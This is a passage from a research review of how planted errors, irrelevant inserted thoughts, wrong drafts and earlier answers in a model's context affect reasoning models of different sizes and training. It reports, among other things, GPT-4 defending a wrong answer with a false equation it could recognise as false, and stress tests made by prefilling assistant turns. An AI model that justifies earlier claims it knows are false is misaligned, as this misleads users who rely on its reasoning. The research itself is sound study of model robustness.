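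Recovery also takes extra reasoning, so a model can reach the right answer after working at length on a passage it eventually drops. After the unrelated sentence, reasoning traces grew by 146% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, by 21% to 30% in the R1-Distill-Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and by 61% in EXAONE-Deep-32B.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The three designs differ in several ways at once:

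| | Yang and colleagues | Li and Goyal | Von Recum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own reasoning before the insertion | None | 0% to 80% of a correct trace | About 10% to 90% of a correct trace |
| Length of the irrelevant text | 10% to 100% of a trace | 20% or 40% of a trace | One sentence |
| Questions | All, whether or not the model could solve them | For the main results, solved eight times out of eight by every model | Solved by every model |
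| Effect of size | Larger models do worse with short irrelevant thoughts | Differs by family and position | The smallest model does worst |

R1-Distill models appear in every column, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. Li and Goyal's detailed results suggest that it matters where the thought is inserted. The next table gives recoverability on the 200 shared questions for three model families. In the last column, the distraction comes after the model's own first paragraph.

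| Family | Parameters (billions) | At the start | At 20% | At 60% | After own first paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen | 1.5 | 44.0% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 89.0% |
| | 7 | 48.5% | 77.0% | 82.5% | 91.5% |
| | 32 | 21.0% | 70.5% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 97.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| | 8 | 71.0% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| | 32 | 32.5% | 74.5% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 | 89.0% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 96.5% |
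| | 7 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 84.5% | 93.0% |

In R1-Qwen, the 32-billion-parameter model recovered less than half as often as the 7-billion-parameter model when the distraction came at the start of the reasoning trace. When the distraction came 60% of the way through, the 32-billion model recovered more often than either smaller model. With 200 questions, the margin of error is at most about seven points, so chance can't explain the reversal. The models, questions and type of distraction were the same at both positions, and DeepSeek had trained all three models by distillation from R1. Moving the distraction later was enough to change the result from one like Yang and colleagues' to one like von Recum and colleagues'.

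This doesn't happen in every model family. In OpenThinker3, whose two models learned from the same teacher, the smaller model recovered more often wherever the thought was inserted. In Qwen3, late insertion narrowed the larger models' disadvantage, but the 32-billion-parameter model never caught up with the smallest.

In these tests, a later insertion also leaves more of the model's own reasoning in place, so the main results don't show which of the two matters. The last column of the table partly separates them, because the model keeps its first paragraph but the distraction still comes very early. Keeping that paragraph raised the recoverability of R1-Qwen-32B from 21.0% to 74.5%. Models usually restate the question there, and Li and Goyal suggest that this anchors the later reasoning. However, scores also changed for insertions at 20% and beyond, where the first paragraph should normally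 have been in place already. R1-Qwen-1.5B, for example, gained 28 points at the 20% mark. Something else probably differed between the two runs, so the exact size of the anchoring effect is doubtful.

A late position in the trace doesn't by itself help a model recover. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed traces by Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue from each. In the traces it shows, the model often succeeded from the early cuts and rarely from the later ones. Keeping more of a trace helps if the trace is correct but hurts if it failed. A correct trace cut at 60% or 80% also contains most of the reasoning needed, so a model that returns to it has less left to do.

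Models do seem vulnerable to errors at the start of their reasoning, even when the inserted text concerns the right question. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the trace with a complete derivation and changed only its result, by 1 or by 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. A model's own text can have a similar effect. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), making models continue from the first 15% of a failed answer lowered scores by nearly 20 points each for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Size had no clear effect, though the test used only ten openings per model. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) reports drops of up to 27.5% from such openings on a mathematics competition, and adding "wait" or "however" did not help the models recover.

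The length of the insertion explains less. Yang and colleagues found that larger models were at the clearest disadvantage when the inserted thoughts were shortest, but von Recum and colleagues inserted a single sentence and most of their larger models recovered. Li and Goyal lengthened the distraction from 20% to 40% of a trace, on questions chosen separately for each model. With the distraction at the start of the trace, recoverability in R1-Qwen fell from 24.0% to 11.6% for the smallest model and from 38.4% to 25.6% for the middle one, but rose from 8.4% to 10.8% for the largest. The smaller models lost much of their advantage, as they did with Yang and colleagues' longer thoughts. In Qwen3, however, the extra length made almost no difference at any size. Nobody has made the comparison needed, between a sentence and a few paragraphs at the very start of the trace.

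The choice of questions can't have produced the inverse trend either. Yang and colleagues included questions that the models couldn't solve, and this favours larger models, which solve more of the questions. But the choice of questions can hide the trend. Among questions that a Qwen3 model had solved eight times out of eight, recoverability fell from 91.3% to 77.9% to 64.7% as model size increased. Among those it had solved only once, the scores were 40.9%, 45.0% and 37.3%. These groups are small, and each model has its own set of hard questions. Still, a test made up of hard problems could easily miss a weakness that shows up on easy ones.

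The prediction view could explain the reversal in R1-Qwen. When the trace begins with thoughts about a different question, the user's message is the only evidence for the real one. Later in the trace, the model's own correct work adds to that evidence, and a model that reads its context well makes more use of this work as well as of the inserted thought. Larger models would then be easier to mislead at the start and harder to mislead later. Skill in solving the problem could also explain the late recoveries just as well, and neither explanation accounts for why Qwen3-32B still trails the smaller models in its family at 60%.

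### What training changes

The Qwen3 models differ in training as well as size. Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and the two smaller ones by distillation from larger Qwen3 models. The steady fall in recoverability could therefore be due to the difference in training method. To test the effect of training at a fixed size, Li and Goyal trained their own small models.

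The first experiment varied the teacher. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned from correct traces written by AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students ended with similar benchmark scores, but the students taught by AM-Thinking-32B, the teacher that recovers worst, also recovered worst. The same held for students with 7 billion parameters. Because the training traces contained only successful solutions, the students must have learned the weakness from the teacher's way of reasoning rather than by copying wrong answers.

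Students don't simply take over their teacher's level, though. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from QwQ-32B and recovers in 95.2% of cases, against 79.7% for QwQ-32B itself.

Reinforcement learning made a larger difference. Once further distillation had stopped helping the students of AM-Thinking-32B, Li and Goyal rewarded them for correct answers to mathematics problems. Recoverability rose by between 15.3% and 28.9% and benchmark scores by between 5.4% and 7.6%, which closed the gap with the students of the other teachers. The released models DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, both trained from R1-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning, also recover more often, in 82.4% and 88.0% of cases against 60.6% for the original.

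Reinforcement learning does not guarantee recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had some reinforcement learning after distillation and still recovers in only a third of cases. Kim and colleagues' small model became worse at abandoning wrong openings after ordinary reinforcement learning. Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning works by exposing a model to failed attempts and rewarding it for recovering from them. If so, its effect should depend on how often the model goes wrong during training, which may be why the results disagree. The inserted texts also differ, since Kim and colleagues used incorrect work on the problem the model was asked to solve.

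The third control was for the amount of training data. LIMO-32B, which its developers trained on only 817 carefully chosen examples, has the lowest recoverability of the 15 models, at 29.3%. Li and Goyal trained some 3-billion-parameter models on 600 or 800 such examples and others on more than 8,000 less carefully chosen ones. The models trained on the small sets did not always recover poorly, but their recoverability varied widely between checkpoints (saved stages of one training run) with similar benchmark scores. LIMO-32B's low figure may therefore partly reflect which checkpoint its developers released.

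These controls are good evidence that training can change recovery a great deal while size stays the same, but they don't show that size is unimportant when training is equal. The two OpenThinker3 models shared a teacher and a method, as did the three R1-Qwen models, and size made a difference in both families. When the distraction came at the start, the larger OpenThinker3 model recovered less often than the smaller one, and the largest R1-Qwen model recovered less often than either of the others. These results run against the view that more capable models are less bound by earlier text.

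### Arithmetic slips and frontier models

The largest model in these three experiments has 70 billion parameters. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, including larger ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave each model school mathematics problems with partly worked solutions to finish. They altered each solution in one of five ways, with 100 problems for each type of change.

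A false arithmetic result did the most harm, almost all of it to small models. Among Mistral's models, the larger ones lost less accuracy. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22%, Ministral 8B from 98% to 69%, and the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large from 97% to 89%. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92% and Qwen3-235B from 99% to 96%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. Some models openly corrected the false result, but GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, accepted a wrong sum without comment and based its answer on it.

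In Aravindan and Kejriwal's linear fit, the share of accuracy that a model keeps after arithmetic errors are inserted rises by 0.194 for every tenfold increase in parameters. For redundant extra steps, it rises by only 0.006, because these steps barely affected even small models. The parameter counts of the closed models are guesses, and no model can keep more than its full accuracy, so the steeper slope mainly reflects improvement from 3 billion parameters upwards. The four open models with more than 100 billion parameters kept between 92% and 97% of their accuracy, with no consistent relation to size.

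More capable models do seem better at recovering from arithmetic errors, which are easy to check. The same was true when the OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models continued solutions with planted errors. The arithmetic test may be less informative about how models treat their own thoughts, because some replies mention "the partial solution", which suggests that the models took the text as material from the user. Also, none of the five changes directed the model to a different problem. Yang and colleagues could not test their irrelevant thoughts on closed models such as OpenAI's o1, because the companies give users no access to the reasoning trace. Their finding that larger models recover less well from thoughts inserted at the start of a trace therefore covers only open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The frontier models that reliably correct a false sum have not been tested in this way.

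## Whether stronger models repeat their own mistakes and defend earlier answers

In a long conversation, most of the assistant's text is the model's own earlier output, including its mistakes, so earlier text can mislead a model even when nobody has tampered with it. Researchers still usually plant the mistakes so they can control how many there are and keep everything else fixed. In one such test, which uses a simple task with many steps, being larger doesn't protect models from the effects of earlier errors, but thinking before each answer does. Thinking helps much less when a model is given a hard problem along with a wrong solution, although the wrong solution hurts the strongest models only slightly.

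### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues, whose formula relates accuracy per step to the length of task a model can finish, also measured self-conditioning directly. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning. In the main experiment, the models replied without writing out any reasoning first. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

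The main measure, turn accuracy, is the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the true total is 57, the model's last reply was 60 and the next word is worth −10, a reply of 50 counts as correct. One mistake therefore doesn't automatically make every later turn wrong, but turn accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

This fall could be caused by the growing length of the conversation or by the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier reply is right, only length can explain a loss. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, so the errors reduce accuracy beyond any effect of length.

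When the history contained no errors, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and those with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But even these models became steadily less accurate as the share of planted errors in the history rose.

Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that self-conditioning "does not reduce by just scaling the model size", but in the caption to their plotted results they claim that scaling increases it. Both statements could describe the same curves. Larger models start with higher accuracy on an error-free history, so they can lose more percentage points and still keep a larger share of their accuracy. The reported results, near-perfect accuracy at first and then a steady decline, are enough to support the abstract. The caption's claim would need to hold on a measure that accounts for the different starting points.

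Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and in-context learning have the same cause: in both, the model produces the most likely continuation of its context, and larger models are better at that. This is the prediction view, and the test suits it well because ninety-nine earlier replies give the model a long series of examples. In that respect, the test is closer to the prompts full of invented dialogues that Anthropic studied than to a single mistake.

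The researchers also read annotated failures of software agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures on the three benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may simply be unable to do better, so these figures can't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

### Why thinking first removes the effect

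When Qwen3 models think before each reply, their accuracy at turn 100 stays stable even if every earlier reply is wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or it may help that the software deletes the models' earlier thoughts from the conversation, which lets them think about each turn afresh. In the reasoning traces the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

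Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because a Qwen3 model uses the same weights with thinking on or off, yet it self-conditions with thinking off. The training's benefit appears only when the model thinks.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This works because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step, with their earlier reasoning left in the conversation, still self-conditioned. But Gemma and Qwen3 also differ in training, and Sinha and colleagues couldn't delete Gemma's earlier reasoning because the models then stopped reasoning.

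Two further tests would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of deleting earlier thoughts. One would leave the earlier thoughts, including wrong ones, in the context of a model trained with reinforcement learning. The other would delete them for a model without that training, while making sure that it still reasoned in every turn. The training would explain the accuracy if only the first model stayed accurate, and the deletion would explain it if only the second did.

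A third explanation is that a model that thinks doesn't need its earlier answers, because it can add up all the numbers again. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested could not add more than about six of these numbers in one reply, so they had to build on the last total. But turn accuracy, as defined, counts a true total that follows a wrong one as a mistake, so a model that started again should have scored badly, unless Sinha and colleagues scored this test against the true total.

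Simply asking models to check doesn't work as well. When told to verify the earlier total in each turn, Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of room in their context. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### A wrong solution to the same problem

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two sets of multiple-choice questions, a test of reasoning about program code, and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. Each prompt gave the model a problem with one or two wrong solutions and instructed it to check each solution step by step, judge it correct or incorrect, and then write its own. The wrong solutions came from the three open models that did best on that task, and the researchers kept only problems that those three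 sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Because the wrong solutions were in the user's message and many came from a different model, the test measures how models respond to a plausible failed attempt in the context more than how they treat their own earlier answers.

Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy on the mathematics. The table gives results with one wrong draft on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The last three columns are calculated from the reported accuracies.

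| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Share of accuracy kept | Odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of | Share kept if the prompt labels the draft wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 93% | 1.6 | not reported |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 83% | 1.6 | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 36% | 4.7 | 34% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 79% | 2.3 | 91% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.8% | 52.4% | 77% | 1.9 | 83% |
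| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 57% | 2.7 | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 44% | 3.3 | 67% |

In Cheng and colleagues' results, larger models usually keep a greater share of their accuracy with one wrong draft, but they don't consistently lose fewer percentage points. Three model families have two sizes each, which gives 24 comparisons over the eight tasks. The larger model keeps a greater share of its accuracy in 20 of them and loses fewer percentage points in 15. Eight of those 15 are the GPT-OSS comparisons, where the larger model is much less affected on every measure. In Nemotron and Qwen3, the larger model loses fewer points in only seven of 16 comparisons. Cheng and colleagues remark that model scale "does not substantially alleviate" the effect. This is fair if it means that no open model escapes the effect, but the GPT-OSS results suggest that scale can reduce it substantially.

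GPT-5's advantage over GPT-OSS-120B is less certain. GPT-5 keeps more of its accuracy, but the odds of a correct answer fall by the same factor for both models. There were also only 13 AIME 2025 problems, so each is worth 7.7 points, which is more than GPT-5 lost. On two of the other three mathematics sets, one wrong draft changed GPT-5's score by about a point or less.

Part of the small models' loss may come from reasonable trust in the drafts. GPT-OSS-20B solves about half of the AIME problems in the test, and the models that wrote the drafts solve two-thirds or more. Trusting those models' drafts would therefore help it on average, but the experiment shows it only the wrong ones. This would make small models look more bound by the text already written than large ones, even if both weighed the evidence equally well.

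To rule out this reason for relying on the draft, Cheng and colleagues stated repeatedly in the prompt that the draft was incorrect. In most cases, accuracy was still lower than without a draft. The Qwen3 and Nemotron models recovered much of the loss on AIME 2025, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 34.1% with the warning and 55.3% without it. It also did worse with the warning on the other three mathematics sets. On one of the multiple-choice sets, five of the six models tested with the warning did better than with no draft, probably because ruling out one option made the choice easier.

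The researchers also looked at the runs in which a model judged the draft incorrect. In those runs, GPT-OSS-20B scored 43.3% on AIME 2025, far above its overall 18.8% but still below its normal level, while Nemotron-7B scored 83.1%, above its normal 67.8%. Much of the damage therefore seems to occur when a model accepts the draft. However, the comparison makes the models look better than they are, because a run that correctly rejects a wrong draft is more likely to involve an easy problem or a good line of reasoning.

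The Game of 24 shows what models take from a draft even when they don't copy it outright. The player must make 24 from four whole numbers, using each number once and any of the four basic operations. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The *tree edit distance* between two attempts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. With the numbers 1, 4, 7 and 8, a wrong draft might be (8 − 4) × 7 − 1 = 27. Relabelling two operations gives 8 × 4 − 7 − 1 = 24, so the distance is 2.

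After seeing a draft, models wrote expressions closer to it, on average, than those they wrote without one. This also happened with two drafts, when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong, and when Cheng and colleagues removed a sentence that allowed models to reuse sound ideas. This shows that a model can reject a solution and still look for answers close to it. Closeness isn't itself an error, since a correct answer may differ from a wrong one by a single operation.

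In another test, GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem and then repeatedly received its own last answer as the draft for its next attempt. Its accuracy gradually declined. When it instead made independent attempts and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose. Fine-tuning the model to start over after rejecting a draft raised its accuracy when given a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. It also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

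### What thinking can and cannot undo

Cheng and colleagues tested models that reason before answering, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on. They deleted the reasoning behind each draft and left only the written solution. Both remedies proposed by Sinha and colleagues, reinforcement learning and removing earlier reasoning, were therefore applied to at least some of these models, but they were not enough.

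The tasks differ in ways that could explain this. In the running sum, the user's words and the dictionary fully determine the answer, each step is easy, and an earlier reply is just a number with no supporting argument, so a model that thinks has little reason to discuss it. In the second experiment, the prompt makes the model start its thinking with the draft, which contains plausible steps towards a wrong answer. Strong models often fail the problem, so finding the flaw in the draft may be as hard as solving the problem.

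Researchers could test this explanation by swapping the conditions. If it is right, asking models that think to examine earlier running totals before continuing should bring back some self-conditioning. Giving models only the wrong final answer to a competition problem, without the solution, should also weaken contextual drag.

The contrast also resembles the results on inserted thoughts, where the position and content of the insertion mattered as much as the model. The skill view fits best when a model can reach the answer independently and reliably. More capable models can do this for more problems, but some problems will always be near the limit of what a model can do.

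### The same mistake several times over

A user who doesn't notice a model's mistake may ask the same question again with the wrong answer still in the conversation. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, reproduced this situation by writing wrong answers into the assistant's earlier turns. The method works even on closed models that no longer accept a prefilled final message. They also tested questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They call it "pigeonholing" when such contexts narrow a model's answers.

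Their strongest models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 problems about shapes in space, accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the assistant's earlier turns contained a wrong answer, and by 39% when the user suggested one. On programming problems, five earlier failures by the assistant lowered accuracy by an average of 36%, and a wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 45%. For each model, the researchers had picked 50 programming problems that it failed on its first try, so these scores can't be used to compare models. The results do show that wrong answers earlier in a conversation can still lower the accuracy of models that do well on benchmarks.

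Pigeonholing can happen even when the earlier answer contains no mistake. Nam and colleagues took open-ended questions from real users and put one of a model's own answers into the conversation five times. On one set of questions, the average number of different answers Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in 50 attempts fell from 49.4 to 7.9. The model is more likely to write what it has apparently written before, and skill at finding errors can't help because there is no error to correct.

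Repetition made the effect stronger. In three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, one earlier mistake lowered accuracy by 10% to 42% and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. The earlier mistakes in this test were picked at random from the wrong multiple-choice options, so the model would rarely have given many of them by itself. The table shows how often a model's wrong answers to a set of difficult science questions matched the wrong answer already in the context. Each question had three wrong options, so a model that ignored the context and chose evenly among them would match it in 33% of its wrong answers.

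| Family | Parameters (billions) | Two earlier wrong answers | Ten earlier wrong answers | One wrong suggestion by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 45% | 98% | 35% |
| | 9 | 70% | 99% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 58% | 75% | 89% |
| | 7 | 67% | 90% | 61% |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 66% | 90% | 77% |
| | 8 | 64% | 77% | 74% |

In this table, model size has no consistent effect on how often a model repeats a wrong answer. With ten earlier mistakes, the larger Qwen2.5 model does so more often than the smaller one, while the larger Llama model does so less often. The table leaves out questions that a model got right, so a model could have a high repeat rate and still make few errors.

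Nam and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how reliably a model solved a question from a clean start and how well it did after seeing wrong answers. The correlation is across questions for the same model, so it shows that a model can fail questions it normally solves, but it doesn't show that stronger models are as vulnerable as weaker ones.

Training changed the results far more than size did. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward small models for answering correctly when the context contained planted mistakes. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 71.6% to 91.5% on school science questions that came with a wrong suggestion from the user. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no planted mistakes, cut its score to 14.4%. Kim and colleagues saw a similar but much smaller loss in their maths model.

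Averaged over models and tasks, training with planted mistakes raised accuracy by 43% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning when the mistakes were the assistant's and by 60% when they were the user's. The benefit varied by task: for Qwen3-4B with three earlier assistant mistakes, average accuracy was 65.2% instead of 47.3% on social reasoning, but 58.4% instead of 58.6% on logical reasoning. The trained models did not reliably improve over several real attempts at a problem. Nam and colleagues point out that a planted mistake may concern a question the model can solve, whereas a model's own mistake often means that it can't. Training can restore accuracy lost to planted mistakes without making the model better at solving the problem.

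### False claims that lead to more false claims

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of models defending their own answers in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a number is prime. Both models began with yes or no more than 95% of the time, before working through any steps, and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 is not prime and supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9,677. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

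In such separate checks, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these errors *snowballed hallucinations*, because the model made a claim it could recognise as false, apparently to stay consistent with its first word.

GPT-4 was also less accurate, at 16.6% against 39.9% for the weaker model, but this is weak evidence that it was more bound by what it had already written. All the numbers in the prime test were prime, and the correct answer in the other two tests was always no, so a model's score depended heavily on which word it tended to start with. After a wrong start, both models always produced a justification. GPT-4 did show a wider gap between what it could recognise and what it wrote. Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the wrong answers, since they no longer had to give an answer first.

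*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides newer evidence on model size from longer answers to factual questions. Another AI model with web search marked each claim in an answer as supported or not. Chakrabarti then compared how often false claims followed false ones with how often they followed true ones. The figures below cover only answers with at least one true and one false claim, which reduces the influence of topics that a model knew nothing about. The models are Qwen3 without thinking, and the last two columns are calculated from the two rates.

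| Parameters (billions) | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference in points | Share of otherwise true claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 | 23% |
| 1.7 | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 | 38% |
| 4 | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 | 34% |
| 8 | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 | 30% |

As the models get larger, the chance that another false claim follows a false one falls from 80% to 50%. The chance of a false claim after a true one falls even faster, so the ratio between the two chances rises at every step. Chakrabarti emphasises this ratio and concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, however, the difference in percentage points hardly changes, and the share of would-be true claims lost, the measure to prefer on Sheps's argument, shrinks. By these two measures, the trend towards stronger snowballing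 is clear only between the two smallest models. In a smaller run that always took the most likely token, even the ratio did not rise steadily, falling from 2.14 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 1.66 for the 8-billion one.

The title's claim that reliability gets worse with size depends on a similar ratio. On one benchmark, the fitted rate of false claims rises over the course of an answer from 63.0% to about 72% for the smallest Qwen3 model, a relative increase of 14%, and from 11.1% to about 28% for the 32-billion-parameter model, a relative increase of 153%. The larger model deteriorates more but is still much more accurate at the end.

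None of this proves that the first false claim causes the next. Errors may cluster because part of an answer covers obscure facts, as when a biography moves from a person's well-known career to their little-known childhood. Chakrabarti used a larger model to steer the smaller one away from tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, and false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. However, the first false claim stayed in the text and the larger model's knowledge guided the rest, so the experiment doesn't isolate the influence of the earlier mistake. A more direct test would replace that claim with a true one and let the smaller model continue unaided.

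### Its own answer or the user's

A model that repeats an earlier answer may be defending its own position, or it may give weight to any answer in the conversation. Tsui helps to separate these explanations by measuring a "blind spot", a model's failure to correct errors in its own turn that it corrects in a user's turn. The blind spot was 52.5% in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4, both closed models. These figures are below the open models' average but still large.

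The larger Llama model had a smaller blind spot. Averaged over Tsui's three sets of problems, the blind spot was 90% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 49% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Training made a bigger difference than size. DeepSeek's R1-Distill versions, fine-tuned on reasoning traces full of corrections, had blind spots of 21% at 8 billion parameters and 1% at 70 billion.

Whether Qwen3 models correct an error in their own turn depends heavily on how they are run. With thinking off and the error in the model's own turn, accuracy was 11.7% for the 14-billion-parameter model, 4.5% for the 32-billion one and 32.8% for the 235-billion one. With thinking on, all three scored between 84% and 90%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with thinking still off, raised accuracy to between 79% and 87%. Each model's weights were the same throughout, so the models were already able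 to correct the error, and size had little effect on whether they did.

Tsui also found a sign of the difference inside two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their internal activity differed consistently between an error in the model's turn and the same error in the user's turn. When Tsui subtracted the average difference from a model's activity as it processed its own error, the model corrected itself more often. The word "Wait" hardly changed this pattern of activity, so it must work largely in some other way.

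Models do not always judge a user's words more critically than their own. In Nam and colleagues' tests, a user's wrong suggestion hurt performance in mathematics and programming at least as much as the assistant's earlier mistakes did. On matters of opinion, an earlier assistant turn had more influence than the user. Models asked to agree or disagree with 56 controversial claims departed from their usual position in under 5% of answers. This rose to 18% when the user took the opposite position and to 28% when an earlier assistant turn did. In the last case, the model gave up its usual view to match a position it had not really taken.

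Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied how a model's earlier answer and outside advice together affect whether it changes its mind. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy, and chose again. The model could see its first choice in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first choice was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the first choice was visible and it received no opposing advice.

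The researchers compared these reactions with Bayes's rule. If a model is p confident in its first choice and an adviser with accuracy a recommends the other option, its confidence should become

p · (1 − a) / [ p · (1 − a) + (1 − p) · a ]

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, this gives 0.63, so the model should become less sure but keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, confidence should rise to 0.90. The models gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. They could therefore hold on to a visible answer when nobody objected, yet overreact when somebody did.

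Kumaran and colleagues found the preference for a visible earlier choice in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They gave the two OpenAI models harder questions to keep accuracy near 75% and avoid ceiling effects. Because the models faced different tasks, the study can't show whether the preference grows or shrinks with size. o1-preview reasons before it answers and still had the preference, so the ability to reason at length doesn't always remove it.

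## Whether the final answer depends on the written reasoning

A misleading passage in the written reasoning can leave a model's answer unchanged for two reasons. The model may detect the error and correct it, or it may not need the passage because it can work out the answer internally before it writes anything. In 2023, the largest models usually depended on their written reasoning less than mid-sized ones did. Newer models can solve much harder problems without writing any reasoning, but a model with this ability may still follow flawed reasoning when it is present.

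### Four tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, about four sentences long on average, and then had to name the most likely answer. The researchers interfered with the reasoning in four ways:

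- *Early answering:* they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
- *Adding a mistake:* they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version from another language model, and the first model wrote the rest.
- *Paraphrasing:* a language model that had not seen the question reworded the beginning, and the first model continued from there.
- *Filler:* they replaced all the reasoning with rows of dots.

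The last two tests check whether the benefit of reasoning has a hidden source. The dots did not raise accuracy, so extra tokens before the answer did not help by themselves. Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy, so the benefit did not depend on the exact wording. Von Recum and colleagues later found that paraphrasing did lower accuracy in reasoning models, but their paraphrases removed hesitations from long traces, and a four-sentence explanation contains few hesitations.

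The first two tests measure how much the answer depends on the text. For each point at which they cut or altered the reasoning, Lanham and colleagues counted how often the model still gave its original answer. Their summary score is roughly

dependence = 1 − average share of unchanged answers

A score of 0 means the interference never changed the answer. The table orders the tasks by how well the model did without reasoning.

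| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Dependence, reasoning cut short | Dependence, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
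| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended most on its written reasoning in the tasks where it was least accurate without it. The rank correlation between accuracy without reasoning and dependence, calculated from these figures, is about −0.9 for both tests. The accuracy gained from reasoning predicts dependence less well, as Lanham and colleagues point out. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet dependence was the second highest. Written reasoning can therefore change many answers without improving overall accuracy much.

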